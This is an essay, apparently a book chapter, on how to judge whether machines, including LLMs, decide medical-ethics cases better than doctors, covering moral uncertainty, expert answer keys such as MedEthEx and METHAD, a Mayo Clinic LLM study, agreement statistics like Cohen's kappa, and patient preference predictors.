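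For judging a machine, whether such pairs exist matters more than whether Chang or the defenders of incomparability are right. Suppose one kidney could go to a woman of thirty who would gain many years from it or to a man of fifty-five who has waited much longer. If neither choice is better, and another month of waiting by the man would not change that, then a machine that selects one patient has not found the better decision. It still has to choose, as a surgeon would, because the kidney will spoil, but it would be a mistake to claim that the other choice would have been worse.

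An answer key should therefore accept either verdict in such cases, or it will count permissible decisions as errors. Few designs have allowed for this. MedEthEx, the ethics adviser from 2006, learned from an ethicist who rated how strongly each of the four principles bore on each possible response and marked one response as right. As Schuster and Kilov note, it needed a definite answer for every training case, so it could not have learned that some cases have no definite answer. A study in which an LLM must answer yes or no has the same defect.

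Incomparability is easy to confuse with incommensurability, which only means that two goods have no common unit. No unit measures both apple pie and a lifetime's achievement, but the achievement clearly contributes more to a good life. *Hard Choices* adds that if many values have no common unit, models for rationing care that score every option on a single scale are inaccurate at best.

### Deciding without knowing which theory is right

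Doctors must also act when they know the medical facts but not how much each moral consideration matters. MacAskill and colleagues call this moral uncertainty and illustrate it with a doctor, Susan, who has one dose of a drug and two dying patients, a human named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. Giving Anne the whole dose would save her but leave her disabled, at a welfare level of 50 out of 100. Giving it to Charlotte would cure her completely, at 100. Splitting the dose equally would leave both at 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts as much as a human's and that it doesn't count at all.

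MacAskill and colleagues conclude that Susan should split the dose, because doing so is only slightly worse than the best option on each view. Giving it all to Anne wastes a chance to do much more good if chimpanzees count, and giving it all to Charlotte lets Anne die for nothing if they don't.

Their main rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness on a theory is the strength of the reasons that theory gives for choosing it. Its expected choiceworthiness is the sum of its choiceworthiness on each theory, weighted by one's credence in that theory (how likely one thinks it is to be true). Splitting scores 49 if chimpanzees don't count and 98 if they do, an average of 73.5. Each of the other options averages 50. Splitting would be marked wrong under an answer key based on either view alone, so a study that uses a single theory could penalise a machine for hedging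 sensibly.

Suppose a hospital needs a policy for when a patient with a dangerous inherited mutation forbids it to tell her sister. It could keep silent, or it could give the patient a month to tell her sister and then warn the sister anyway. The scores below are invented, and higher is better.

| Theory | Credence | Keep silent | Warn after a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty-based | 45% | 10 | 8 |
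| Virtue-based | 15% | 8 | 6 |
| Consequentialist | 40% | 0 | 10 |
| **Expected choiceworthiness** | | **5.7** | **8.5** |

Warning is the better choice overall because it is far better than silence on one of the three theories and only slightly worse on the other two. Those two include the most likely theory and have a combined credence of 60%.

MacAskill and colleagues object to following whichever theory seems most likely, because the result would depend on how one divides the theories. If the hospital noticed that the duty-based theory had two versions and gave each 22.5%, consequentialism would become the most likely theory and the policy would switch from silence to warning, even though both versions of the duty-based theory still favoured silence.

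A more serious problem with the rule they defend is that it assumes a point on one theory is worth the same as a point on another. The duty-based theory's scale is arbitrary, and multiplying both of its scores by five, to get 50 and 40, doesn't change how it ranks the policies. But the overall scores become 23.7 for silence and 22.9 for warning. The overall ranking flips at a multiplier of about 4.1, and neither the medical facts nor the credences determine which multiplier is correct.

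The wrong scale can also let one theory outweigh all the others. MacAskill and colleagues quote the philosopher Brian Hedden's example of a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halve average happiness. If a unit of total happiness is worth the same as a unit of average happiness, the rule favours the policy unless one is more than 99.9999999916% sure that the average is what matters.

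MacAskill and colleagues reply that some comparisons between theories are easy. If two theories differ only over whether animals count, it is natural to assume that a human life has the same value on both. A duty-based theory and a consequentialist one may have no such value in common. For theories that can't be compared, they propose rescaling the scores so that each theory's are equally spread out, which is meant to give every theory equal influence. If this were done for the hospital's two policies alone, the gap between them would be the same size on every theory, and silence would win by 60% to 40%. This is a fair method when nothing better is available, but MacAskill and colleagues don't claim that it reveals what is really at stake.

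A machine that maximised expected choiceworthiness would depend on credences and scales that somebody had chosen, so its designers could not show that it was better than doctors just by pointing out that it considered every theory.

### Better on every reasonable theory

A more cautious claimant can avoid credences and scales by claiming that one policy is at least as good as another on every reasonable theory and better on some. MacAskill and colleagues call this dominance. In their example, Jane would enjoy foie gras and a vegetarian risotto equally but is unsure whether animals matter morally. The risotto is better if animals matter and no worse if they don't, so she should order it.

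In some medical decisions, one option dominates another. Suppose a kidney exchange program finds a set of swaps in which everyone who would have received a kidney under the hospital's old method still receives an equally good one, and two more patients also receive kidneys. It's hard to think of a reasonable ethical theory that would rank this set lower. But if the larger set leaves out one patient whom the old method would have helped, a theory that gives her a claim to that kidney may rank the larger set lower, so it no longer dominates.

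Most disputed cases are like the second version. In the table above, neither policy about the sister dominates the other. Arguments that seem to rely on dominance also tend to weaken as people consider more theories. Several philosophers had argued for vegetarianism by claiming that all the moral risk lies in eating meat. MacAskill and colleagues answer that buying meat causes farmers to raise more animals, some of which have fairly happy lives, and that on some consequentialist theories it may be wrong not to create those lives. Accepting another theory as reasonable can remove a dominance comparison from the list, but it cannot add one unless the options had tied on every theory so far.

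A claimant can't shorten the list much by calling awkward theories unreasonable, at least by Schuster and Kilov's definition. They count a moral outlook as reasonable if it is coherent and compatible with basic liberal values, such as respect for individual rights and tolerance of different ideas of a good life. That excludes a theory that lets doctors ignore what women want, but it includes most of the positions that people defend in ethics committees.

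Dominance is more useful for judging a whole record. Suppose doctors and a machine each decide the same 100 cases, each with two options. All reasonable theories agree on 70 of the cases, and the doctors get 60 of these right while the machine gets 68. Two theories, X and Y, give opposite answers on the other 30. The doctors side with X in 20 of them and with Y in 10, and the machine sides with each in 15. The doctors therefore score 80 by theory X and 70 by theory Y, while the machine scores 83 by both. If all errors count equally, the machine has the better record on both theories, so we don't have to choose between them to compare the records.

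However, the machine's advantage is secure only in the 70 undisputed cases. In the disputed ones, the doctors did better according to theory X and the machine did better according to theory Y. A hospital that bought the machine to resolve its hardest cases would therefore have no evidence that it resolves them well.

### Whether disagreement makes the claim empty

Some people think moral disagreement makes it impossible to judge whether a machine's decisions are ethically better than a human's. They argue that thoughtful people, including those who study ethics for a living, disagree about right and wrong, and that no test can show who is correct. Calling a machine "better than humans" would then only mean that its decisions are closer to what the speaker thinks is right.

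The premise about tests is plausible for disputed cases, which no biopsy can settle. But the conclusion covers every case, including those people agree on. MacAskill and colleagues argue that most of us are too sure of our moral views, yet they think it reasonable to be highly confident that killing an innocent adult is wrong, other things being equal.

Medicine also has clear cases. A surgeon who wants practice must not get it by operating on a competent adult who has refused the operation. Realists can regard this as a moral fact. Constructivists can point out that nobody who might turn out to be the patient would agree to a principle allowing it. Relativists will find that the norms of practically any modern hospital forbid it, and expressivists can condemn it as firmly as anyone else. If a machine proposed such operations less often than surgeons performed them, it would be better in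 that respect on all four accounts.

Even cases this clear can show a difference between a machine and a doctor. Few doctors would operate for practice, but a doctor who fully accepts the rule about consent can still break it because he is in a hurry, or because he assumes that an old man with a stammer can't understand the question. Those are errors by his own standards. A machine that made fewer of them would be better than he is, and calling it ethically better would mean more than that somebody liked it.

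The argument from disagreement does succeed against a bolder claim, that a machine has been shown to decide disputed cases better. A good record in clear cases does not show this, because the pattern the machine has learned may not hold in disputed ones. People might still have reason to accept the machine's decision if it came from a fair procedure, as the losers of a vote accept the result, but a fair procedure would not make the decision correct.

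Agreement also doesn't prove that a case is clear. Schuster and Kilov imagine a society that glorifies youth, in which most people wrongly believe that the old should bear risks to protect the young. A machine trained on their judgments would learn the same error. In 1961, American doctors largely agreed on not telling patients they had cancer, but that agreement was among the people withholding the diagnosis. The rule against operating without consent has much wider support, including from the patients it protects.

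## Scoring the machine by agreement with experts

Most researchers who need an answer key get it from experts. They collect cases, ask doctors or ethicists what to do in each one, put the same cases to the machine and count how often the answers match. The method is inexpensive, and nobody has to choose a moral theory first. Designers also train machines that give ethics advice on expert judgments, so they may use the same judgments both to build a machine and to score it. A high score shows that the machine agrees with the experts, which is good only where the experts are right.

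### A rule learned from an ethicist's ratings

Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, describe how they built MedEthEx, which advises on a single dilemma. When a competent adult has refused a treatment that a health worker recommends, the worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind, but can't force the treatment on them.

The ethicist who trained MedEthEx rated both options in each case from −2 to +2, using three of the four principles and leaving out justice. Take a man who refuses, on long-standing religious grounds, an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life. Accepting his refusal scores −2 on non-maleficence, −2 on beneficence and +2 on autonomy. Trying again scores +2, +2 and −1. The program works with the differences between the two options, and it needed only four cases:

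| Refusal | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy | Right option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-saving antibiotic, on religious grounds | −4 | −4 | +3 | Accept |
| Medicine that eases a passing virus, because of a false rumour | 0 | −2 | +2 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | −2 | −2 | +2 | Try again |
| Safe surgery for a large growth on the face, because he is resigned to being an outcast | 0 | −4 | +2 | Try again |

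(Each number is the rating for accepting the refusal minus the rating for trying again.)

A technique called inductive logic programming then searches for a general rule that fits every right answer and none of the wrong ones. Under the rule it found, the worker should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some preventable harm or deprive the patient of a large improvement in quality of life. Otherwise, the worker should accept the refusal.

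This rule covers all 18 combinations of ratings that the dilemma allows: three levels of harm, three levels of lost benefit, and a refusal that is or is not fully autonomous. It recommends accepting all nine fully autonomous refusals and challenging seven of the other nine. Most of the moral difficulty is therefore in judging whether a refusal is fully autonomous, which the user has to do before the program can start. For example, the man with the growth on his face was resigned, and his doctor put this down to depression. A doctor who took the resignation for the man's settled view of his own life would enter a different number, and the program would recommend accepting his refusal.

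The right answers came from a book by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist, whose views, according to Anderson and colleagues, reflect a general consensus. They acknowledge that the program can learn only as far as experts agree. Their earlier program, Jeremy, named after Jeremy Bentham, added up pleasure and displeasure. They moved on from it because most ethicists think the theory behind it could permit killing one person to save five. So they used expert intuition to test the moral theory as well as the machine. Schuster and Kilov add that MedEthEx cannot learn from two trainers who disagree, so it can at most predict what its own trainer would have said.

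### METHAD

*Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) describes METHAD, a program designed to handle many kinds of dilemma about whether to give, continue or stop a treatment. It takes 20 inputs for each case. Some describe the patient's current health, the likely course without treatment, the possible gains and harms in length and quality of life, and the odds of each. The user also enters the patient's willingness to take risks and moves a slider to show whether the patient cares more about a longer life or a better one. Other inputs record the patient's age group, the patient's capacity (on a four-grade scale), how well an advance directive fits the decision, and how much the surrogate knows about the patient's wishes.

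The inputs feed a fuzzy cognitive map, a network in which each node stands for something a person can name, such as capacity or the principle of beneficence. METHAD's map has 21 nodes and 54 links, and each link has a positive or negative weight. At every step, each node multiplies the values of the nodes that feed it by the weights of their links and adds the results, and an S-shaped function converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose, with invented weights, that the autonomy node receives a value of 1 for full capacity through a link of weight 2, and a value of 1 for adulthood through a link of weight 1. The sum is 3, which a standard S-curve converts to about 0.95. The steps repeat until the values settle, and an output node then gives a number between 0, strongly against the treatment, and 1, strongly in favour. Meier and colleagues counted 0.5 or more as a recommendation to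 treat.

A genetic algorithm sets the weights. It starts with random sets, keeps those whose outputs come closest to the experts' answers, combines them into new sets, and occasionally alters one at random. It stops when the outputs no longer improve.

The team rejected court judgments as a source for those answers because law and ethics can diverge, and public surveys because a survey can't convey enough detail about each patient. Instead, they took 69 cases of the kind that come before ethics committees from published casebooks. Where a book did not suggest a solution, the team's own ethicists entered the decision they thought committees would most likely reach. An ethicist can predict that decision and still think it wrong. Meier and colleagues accept that committee decisions are not objectively correct, and say the aim of such a program is to replicate committees' usual advice.

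METHAD leaves out justice because there is no agreed theory of how to share medical resources, and countries' health systems follow different theories. It therefore considers one patient at a time, and the user has to decide separately whether a treatment costs too much.

The team trained METHAD on two thirds of the cases and tested it on the rest, using three different splits and ten models for each split. METHAD agreed with the experts in 92% of training cases but only 75% of test cases. In testing, agreement was 92% for refusals of treatment, 83% for withholding or withdrawing treatment, 60% for requests for futile treatment and 27% for mental health, though there were only three mental health cases.

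The figure for refusals is high, but METHAD at first recommended treating competent patients who had refused highly beneficial treatment, with outputs 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the experts' answers. It had learned from other cases to recommend treatment when the benefit is large and the side effects are few. The team reduced the error by adding variants of cases in which autonomy decides the matter. They could do this because they recognised the mistake, but in harder cases a mistake might go unnoticed. Refusals also made up only 11 of the 69 cases, so a program could get them all wrong and still agree with the experts 84% of the time.

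### What the commentators said

METHAD drew many responses. Benzinger and colleagues found that most of the 44 papers in their review referred either to METHAD or to a program for predicting patients' preferences. On the project's website, *METHAD*, Meier, Hein and colleagues list 26 commentators or groups of commentators.

Coin and Dubljević (2022), in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, object that many of the inputs are subjective, so two nurses could describe the same patient differently and get different advice. The test results would not show this, because METHAD's team entered the inputs themselves. Coin and Dubljević also think METHAD leans towards treating. One of their reasons, the lack of a neutral midpoint, seems weak, since the cut-off favours treatment only when the output is exactly 0.5. Their better reason is that beneficence and non-maleficence both measure outcomes,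 so the calculation counts outcomes twice and leaves out fairness. One would expect such a design to have trouble with refusals, as METHAD did early on.

Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Justice*, focus on METHAD's omission of justice. They build software that helps committees decide who may use genetic data, so they are not opposed to automation, but they call any algorithm that leaves out justice unethical. They argue that access to critical care is already unequal and that a program like METHAD would work inside that unequal system. Calling METHAD unethical seems too harsh, since it was a prototype that never advised on a real patient. The criticism would be fair if a hospital used METHAD to decide who stays in intensive care, where keeping one patient often means turning away another. Rahimzadeh and colleagues broadly support checking such programs against human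 decisions, but warn that human judgments draw on several ethical frameworks at once and can be inconsistent.

Three other commentators, Sauerbrei, Hallowell and Kerasidou, call METHAD a classic case of "technical sweetness", meaning that its designers built it because they could, before asking what good or harm it might do. The designers replied later in 2022. According to the abstract on the philosophy archive PhilArchive, their reply divides the commentaries into criticisms of how they developed METHAD and doubts about whether anyone should use such systems.

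### Allowing for chance

METHAD's 75% score is hard to interpret without knowing how often the experts recommended treatment. If they recommended it in 70% of cases, a program that ignored all information about the patient and always recommended treatment would score 70%.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

> κ = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*)

*A* is the share of cases in which two raters give the same verdict. *C* is the share in which they would match by chance if each kept the same proportion of yes answers but assigned them to cases at random. If one rater answers yes in a share *a* of the cases and the other in a share *b*, then *C* = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and negative for agreement below it. The program that always answers "treat" has an *A* of 0.7 and a *C*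 of 0.7, so its kappa is 0.

Cohen's version compares two raters. For a panel, researchers often use a version by the statistician Joseph Fleiss, which has the same form but counts pairs of raters. If *k* of *n* raters say yes to a case, the share of pairs who agree about it is

> [*k*(*k* − 1) + (*n* − *k*)(*n* − *k* − 1)] / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

With five doctors, a unanimous case scores 1, a four-to-one split scores 0.6 and a three-to-two split scores 0.4. *A* is the average of these scores over all cases. *C* is *y*² + (1 − *y*)², where *y* is the share of all the panel's answers that were yes.

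### The Mayo Clinic study

Mugu and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic used both versions of kappa in 2025. They wrote 44 short yes-or-no cases about patient autonomy, on subjects such as capacity, confidentiality and refusal of treatment. In one, a 79-year-old man with a history of heart attack has chest pain. His wife has called an ambulance, but he refuses any help. He is in distress but knows who and where he is. The question is whether the crew should take him to hospital.

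Five physicians from emergency medicine, surgery and radiology answered the cases, and their majority answer served as the answer key. The physicians agreed well with one another (Fleiss's kappa 0.77). If yes and no answers were about equally common, two physicians picked at random would have agreed about 88% of the time, and at least one physician would have disagreed with the majority in between 8 and 13 of the 44 cases.

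The researchers then gave the cases to three LLMs that newer models have since replaced. After recording the first answers, they revised the prompts to bring the models' answers closer to the panel's.

| Model | Matches before | Kappa before | Matches after | Kappa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 27 of 44 | 0.32 | 39 of 44 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 22 of 44 | 0 | 38 of 44 | 0.73 |
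| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 26 of 44 | 0.14 | 40 of 44 | 0.82 |

Gemini matched the panel half the time, yet its kappa is 0. The simplest way to get this result is for the panel and the model each to say yes to half the cases, with no connection between their answers:

| | Panel says yes | Panel says no |
|---|---|---|
| **Model says yes** | 11 | 11 |
| **Model says no** | 11 | 11 |

The 22 matches are on the diagonal. Chance alone would produce an agreement rate of (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5, or 22 of 44, so kappa is 0. A model that said yes to all 44 cases would also get a kappa of 0.

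But a model that matches half the panel's verdicts doesn't always have a kappa of 0. If the panel had said yes to 33 of the 44 cases and the model to only 11, chance would produce fewer matches, and 22 matches would give a kappa of 0.2. If both had said yes to 33, the kappa would be −0.33. This is how ChatGPT's kappa could be more than twice LLaMA's when ChatGPT had only one more match. For both kappas to be right, the two models must have said yes at rather different rates, which is hard to reconcile with the kappa of 0.73 that Mugu and colleagues report among the three models. A study should therefore publish the full table of yes and no answers along with the kappa.

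The improvement after the researchers revised the prompts is large, but they measured it on the same 44 cases they had used to make the revisions. They kept revising until they could not reduce the number of mismatches, and they report no separate set of test cases. Some improvement is inevitable with this method. If someone tried 20 prompts that each made the model answer at random, the best of them would match the panel in about 28 of 44 cases by luck. That kind of luck doesn't explain 38 or 40 matches, but these figures don't show how well a revised prompt would do on a new case. The 95% confidence intervals are also wide (0.59 to 0.96 for ChatGPT) and don't account for the tuning. METHAD's agreement was 17 percentage points lower on cases it hadn't trained on than on those it had.

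The revisions could also give away the answer. In one case, a teacher has brought nine-year-old Rachel to hospital after she broke her elbow at school. She needs surgery, but it is not an emergency. The original question was whether the surgeon could proceed, and Gemini answered yes, because surgery was in her best interest. The researchers then had ChatGPT refine the question, which became whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority to proceed". Gemini answered no, because her guardians had to consent.

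The second answer is better, but the new question had already identified consent as the issue. The case mainly tests whether someone notices that nobody has asked the parents, and a surgeon who thought to ask Gemini about consent would hardly need its answer. The original question was also ambiguous, since "can the surgeon proceed" might mean whether the operation is medically sensible. Some of Gemini's early mismatches may therefore have come from poor wording, in which case its first score was too low and its last one too high.

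The models' final kappas, from 0.73 to 0.82, measure agreement with a majority after tuning, whereas the physicians' 0.77 measures agreement with one another without tuning. The similar values therefore don't show that the models had become as good as another doctor on the panel. A fairer comparison would score each physician against the majority of the other four, then score the model on new cases against the same four.

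### Why a machine cannot outscore the panel

A machine scored against a panel's verdicts can at best tie with the panel, because the study counts every mismatch as the machine's error, even where the panel is wrong. The scoring can also rank a machine that copies the panel's mistakes above one that is right more often, and this problem grows as machines improve. If a panel is right in 90% of yes-or-no cases, a machine that was always right would match it in 90%, while a machine that copied its every mistake would match it in 100%. A machine that was right in 90% of cases, but made its mistakes independently of the panel's, would match it in only 82% (81% where both are right and 1% where both are wrong).

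A machine that only ties with the panel can still beat the panel's individual members. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed in 1785 how a majority can be more reliable than the people in it. If five judges are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all five are right in about 33% of cases, exactly four in 41% and exactly three in 20%. The majority is therefore right about 94% of the time. A machine that always gave the majority's verdict would also be right about 94% of the time, compared with 80% for each judge.

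This is a good reply, and it matters in practice because patients at night usually get one doctor's judgment rather than a vote of five. It supports the claim that the machine is better than a single doctor, but not that it is better than the panel. It also assumes that the judges don't make the same mistakes and that each is right more often than not. If five judges are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 32% of the time.

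### When experts share a mistake

Doctors who attended similar medical schools and work under the same laws are unlikely to make independent mistakes. Suppose that in one case in ten all five judges are wrong because of a habit they share as doctors, and that in the rest each is independently right 89% of the time. Each judge is still right 80% of the time overall, but the majority is now right in 89% of cases instead of 94%, and adding more judges could not raise that above 90%. If the judges share all their mistakes, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single judge.

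A high kappa among the experts does not rule out shared mistakes. Two independent judges who are each right 80% of the time agree in 68% of yes-or-no cases, while two who share every mistake agree in all of them. The Mayo physicians' agreement would fit five independent people who are each right about 94% of the time, but it would equally fit five who are right less often and make the same mistakes. The three LLMs in the study also agreed with one another far more than any of them initially agreed with the physicians, so if the cases had right answers, at least one of the two groups must have shared errors.

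American doctors' views on telling patients they have cancer show how far a profession's agreement can move. Donald Oken surveyed doctors at a Chicago hospital in 1961, and 90% of those who answered preferred not to tell. Novack, Plumer and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to 699 staff at a university hospital in 1977 (*Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient*, 1979). Of the 264 who replied, 97% preferred to tell.

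The two groups worked in different hospitals, and most of the staff in the later survey didn't reply, so the exact size of the change is uncertain, though its direction is not in much doubt. If 90% of doctors were against telling the patient, a randomly chosen panel of five would have had a majority against it 99% of the time. A machine that recommended telling the patient would have been marked wrong on that question, and the panel's near-unanimity would have made that result look certain.

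In both surveys, doctors gave clinical experience as the main reason for their policy. Novack and colleagues observe that experience had shaped two opposite policies, and that doctors were still relying on emotional conviction instead of well-designed studies. This is a reason to doubt that long experience qualifies someone to write an answer key. Doctors in 1961 could have learned from experience how patients react to bad news, but they told patients the truth so rarely that they had little chance to see what happened afterward.

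Changed circumstances may explain part of the reversal. Treatments had improved by 1977, and a diagnosis that offers some hope is easier to give and to hear. But even patients with no hope of a cure had reasons to want the truth, so it is hard to believe that silence was right for nine patients in ten. CancerNetwork, a website for cancer specialists, connects the change with shared decision-making, which separates what benefits a patient from what is medically best. On that account, the earlier doctors had left out a consideration, and asking more doctors like them could not have corrected the mistake.

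Panels from the same period can also differ between countries. In one international survey, cancer specialists in Italy, Japan and Spain estimated that fewer than 40% of their colleagues used the word "cancer" with patients, while those in Norway and Sweden put the figure above 80%. A machine trained on Swedish verdicts would have scored badly against a Spanish panel.

### Whether there are moral experts

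Using experts as the standard assumes that some people are better than others at judging what is right. Philosophers have long disputed this. C. D. Broad held that moral philosophers have no information about right and wrong that the public lacks. Peter Singer replied in 1972 that they do have advantages, because they are practised at spotting bad arguments, understand moral concepts, and can think about moral problems full-time.

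Singer is surely right that these things help, but they may help less than he hoped. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman reported in 2012 that the order in which people read moral dilemmas influenced professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. The order has nothing to do with the right answer, so training had not protected the philosophers from at least one clear source of error.

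Even if there are moral experts, somebody has to identify them. In disputed cases, people can't independently check an expert's verdict any more than a machine's, and reputation and qualifications are poor substitutes for such a check. The Mayo panel had no ethicists, and few people who do ethics consultations in American hospitals have an advanced qualification in bioethics.

But writing an answer key for clear cases requires only modest expertise. Anyone who knows the rules on consent for children can see that Rachel's surgeon must contact her parents. Ethics consultants know such rules, have seen many cases, and notice issues that a busy surgeon would miss. Their verdicts are a reasonable standard in cases like hers, even if they have no special access to moral truth. They would need something closer to such access to settle whether a feeding tube should stay in when the family is divided.

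Those are also the cases in which consultants are likely to disagree. Anderson and colleagues chose medicine partly because they thought specialists in medical ethics agreed more than those in other fields of applied ethics. Schuster and Kilov reply that specialists in medical ethics differ over cases, general principles and ethical frameworks. In the early 1990s, Ellen Fox, who later led the survey of American consultation services, and Carol Stocking asked ethics consultants about prolonging the lives of patients in a persistent vegetative state. The consultants' recommendations varied considerably, so two hospitals with the same patient could have received opposite expert advice.

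Disagreement among experts limits what a machine's agreement with them can show. If two consultants agree with each other in 70% of hard cases, a machine that agrees with one of them in 70% is doing as well as a colleague would, and a machine that reached 95% would mostly be reproducing that consultant's personal views. Scoring against a majority vote hides the disagreement, because a case that splits the panel three to two counts as much as a unanimous one. If a study reported split and unanimous cases separately, readers could see whether the machine fails where every expert agrees, which is a serious fault, or only where the experts are divided.

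## Scoring the machine by what the patient would have chosen

Experts who disagree about whether to remove a feeding tube may still agree that the patient's own view should decide it. If the patient is unconscious, someone has to work out what that view would be. "Better than humans" has its clearest meaning here, which is that the machine is right more often than a relative about what the patient would have chosen.

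This approach rests on the substituted judgment standard, under which a surrogate should make the decision the patient would make in the present circumstances if he were able to. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits the standard into a question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that acting on the answer is right. Accuracy studies test only the first part.

Substituted judgment also has a limited place in the order of standards set out in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026). Wishes the patient expressed beforehand, ideally in an advance directive, come first. Surrogates turn to substituted judgment when there are no such wishes, and to the patient's best interests when nobody knows enough about him to say what he would have chosen.

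### How well relatives predict

Researchers can't ask a patient in a coma what he wants, so they put hypothetical scenarios to people who can still answer. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) quotes a typical one. A major stroke has left you in a coma and on a breathing machine, and after a few months the doctor thinks you are unlikely to wake. Should the doctor try to revive you if your heart stops? The patient answers, and the surrogate separately predicts the patient's answer.

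A 2006 review by the same researchers pooled 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates correctly predicted the patient's answer about 68% of the time. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* gives the review's 95% confidence interval as 63% to 72%. It also reports that accuracy was 79% for scenarios about the patient's current health but only 58% for those involving dementia, a condition that often makes a surrogate necessary. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a median accuracy of 71%, with results ranging from 33% to 100%.

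In the studies that Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed, surrogates were no more accurate than the next of kin even when the patient had chosen them or discussed treatment with them. Several studies found that doctors predicted even less accurately than surrogates, so a machine that was more accurate than doctors might still be no more accurate than the surrogates, who normally decide.

Real decisions may match patients' wishes less often than these figures suggest, because many surrogates aren't trying to predict what the patient would choose. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates, mainly white, educated American women, gave more weight to the patient's well-being than to the patient's preferences. A daughter who chooses what she thinks is kindest for her father may depart from substituted judgment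 even if she knows what he would have chosen.

### Predicting from other people or from the patient's own words

Shalowitz and colleagues compared surrogates with a very crude predictor. It was a single rule, derived from opinion surveys, that people want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise refuse it. Where a scenario gave no odds, the researchers took gloomy wording to mean refusal and hopeful wording to mean acceptance. The rule matched patients' answers in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates matched them in 78.4% in the same scenarios. Both figures exceed surrogates' overall accuracy of 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier than the ones the researchers left out.

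The rule used nothing about the patient except the medical outlook. Years of living with someone had given relatives no overall advantage over it.

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea into the patient preference predictor. A large survey would record people's characteristics, such as age, sex, education and religion, and the treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then estimate how likely an incapacitated patient with given characteristics is to want a treatment. As Funer and Hempeler describe the proposal, doctors and surrogates could use the estimate in discussion, follow it unless the surrogate objected, or follow it unless there was a compelling reason to think it contradicted the patient's values.

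The personalised version would learn from the patient instead. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, propose training an LLM further on material such as the patient's emails, blog posts, health records and questionnaire answers. Doctors or relatives could then ask this "digital psychological twin" about the treatment. As of April 2026, the researchers had not yet completed or formally tested a prototype. They also welcome a suggestion that people use the program while still well, correct its predictions and adopt them as an advance directive.

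### The base-rate trap

If 80% of patients would refuse a treatment, a program that always answers "refuse" is right 80% of the time and has learned nothing about anyone. Suppose it competes with relatives who are right about three quarters of the patients in each group:

| Of 100 patients | Program that always answers "refuse" | Relatives |
|---|---|---|
| Correct about the 80 who would refuse | 80 | 60 |
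| Correct about the 20 who would accept | 0 | 15 |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 75% |
| Average of the accuracy in each group | 50% | 75% |

The program is more accurate overall, but only the relatives can distinguish patients who want the treatment from those who would refuse it. If the treatment is life-saving, following the program would deny it to all 20 patients who wanted it. Following the relatives would deny it to 5 of them and impose it on 20 patients who would have refused. Overall accuracy doesn't reflect this difference because it counts every mistake the same.

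A high agreement rate can hide a failure to identify the patients who would refuse treatment. For *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013) presented stroke scenarios to 200 emergency patients who had not been diagnosed with stroke, and to the companions who might have to decide for them. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, patient and companion agreed in 96% of pairs. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so a program that always answered "treat" would have been right 97.5% of the time. The companions identified only one of the five patients who would have refused, and Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.18.

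Bryant and colleagues think that kappa understates agreement when nearly everyone gives the same answer, and they prefer another statistic, which gives 0.96. The higher figure is more useful to a hospital that wants to know how many patients would get the drug they wanted, but it is poor evidence that the companions knew what individual patients wanted. Patients were more evenly divided on whether to join a trial that adjusts the odds of receiving each treatment as results come in, and agreement on that question fell to 49%. The companions still rated their certainty at 7.5 out of 10 on average.

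### Tests with survey data and language models

In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke, Schopp and colleagues built what they describe as the first patient preference predictor to use machine learning. They used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of older people to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. One model used demographic data, another used information that a health record would probably contain, and a third added richer information about personal preferences. They repeatedly trained the models on four fifths of the data and tested them on the rest. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best had a mean accuracy of 70.6%.

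How good that figure is depends on how many participants wanted resuscitation. Vilpert, Meier and colleagues (2023), in *Older adults' medical preferences for the end of life*, analysed 1,430 people from the Swiss part of the same survey and found that 58.6% wanted it. If the proportion was similar in the larger sample, a program that always answered "resuscitate" would have scored about 59%, so the best model gained roughly 12 percentage points by telling people apart, a real but modest improvement.

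On another survey question, 92.2% of respondents said they would forgo life-prolonging treatment if they were very unlikely to regain mental capacity. A program could score 92.2% on that question by predicting refusal for everyone, which would be less of an achievement than scoring 70.6% on resuscitation. For the same reason, the Swiss study's comparison with partners is better evidence than its comparison with typical surrogate accuracy in other studies, where the questions and the share of refusals were different.

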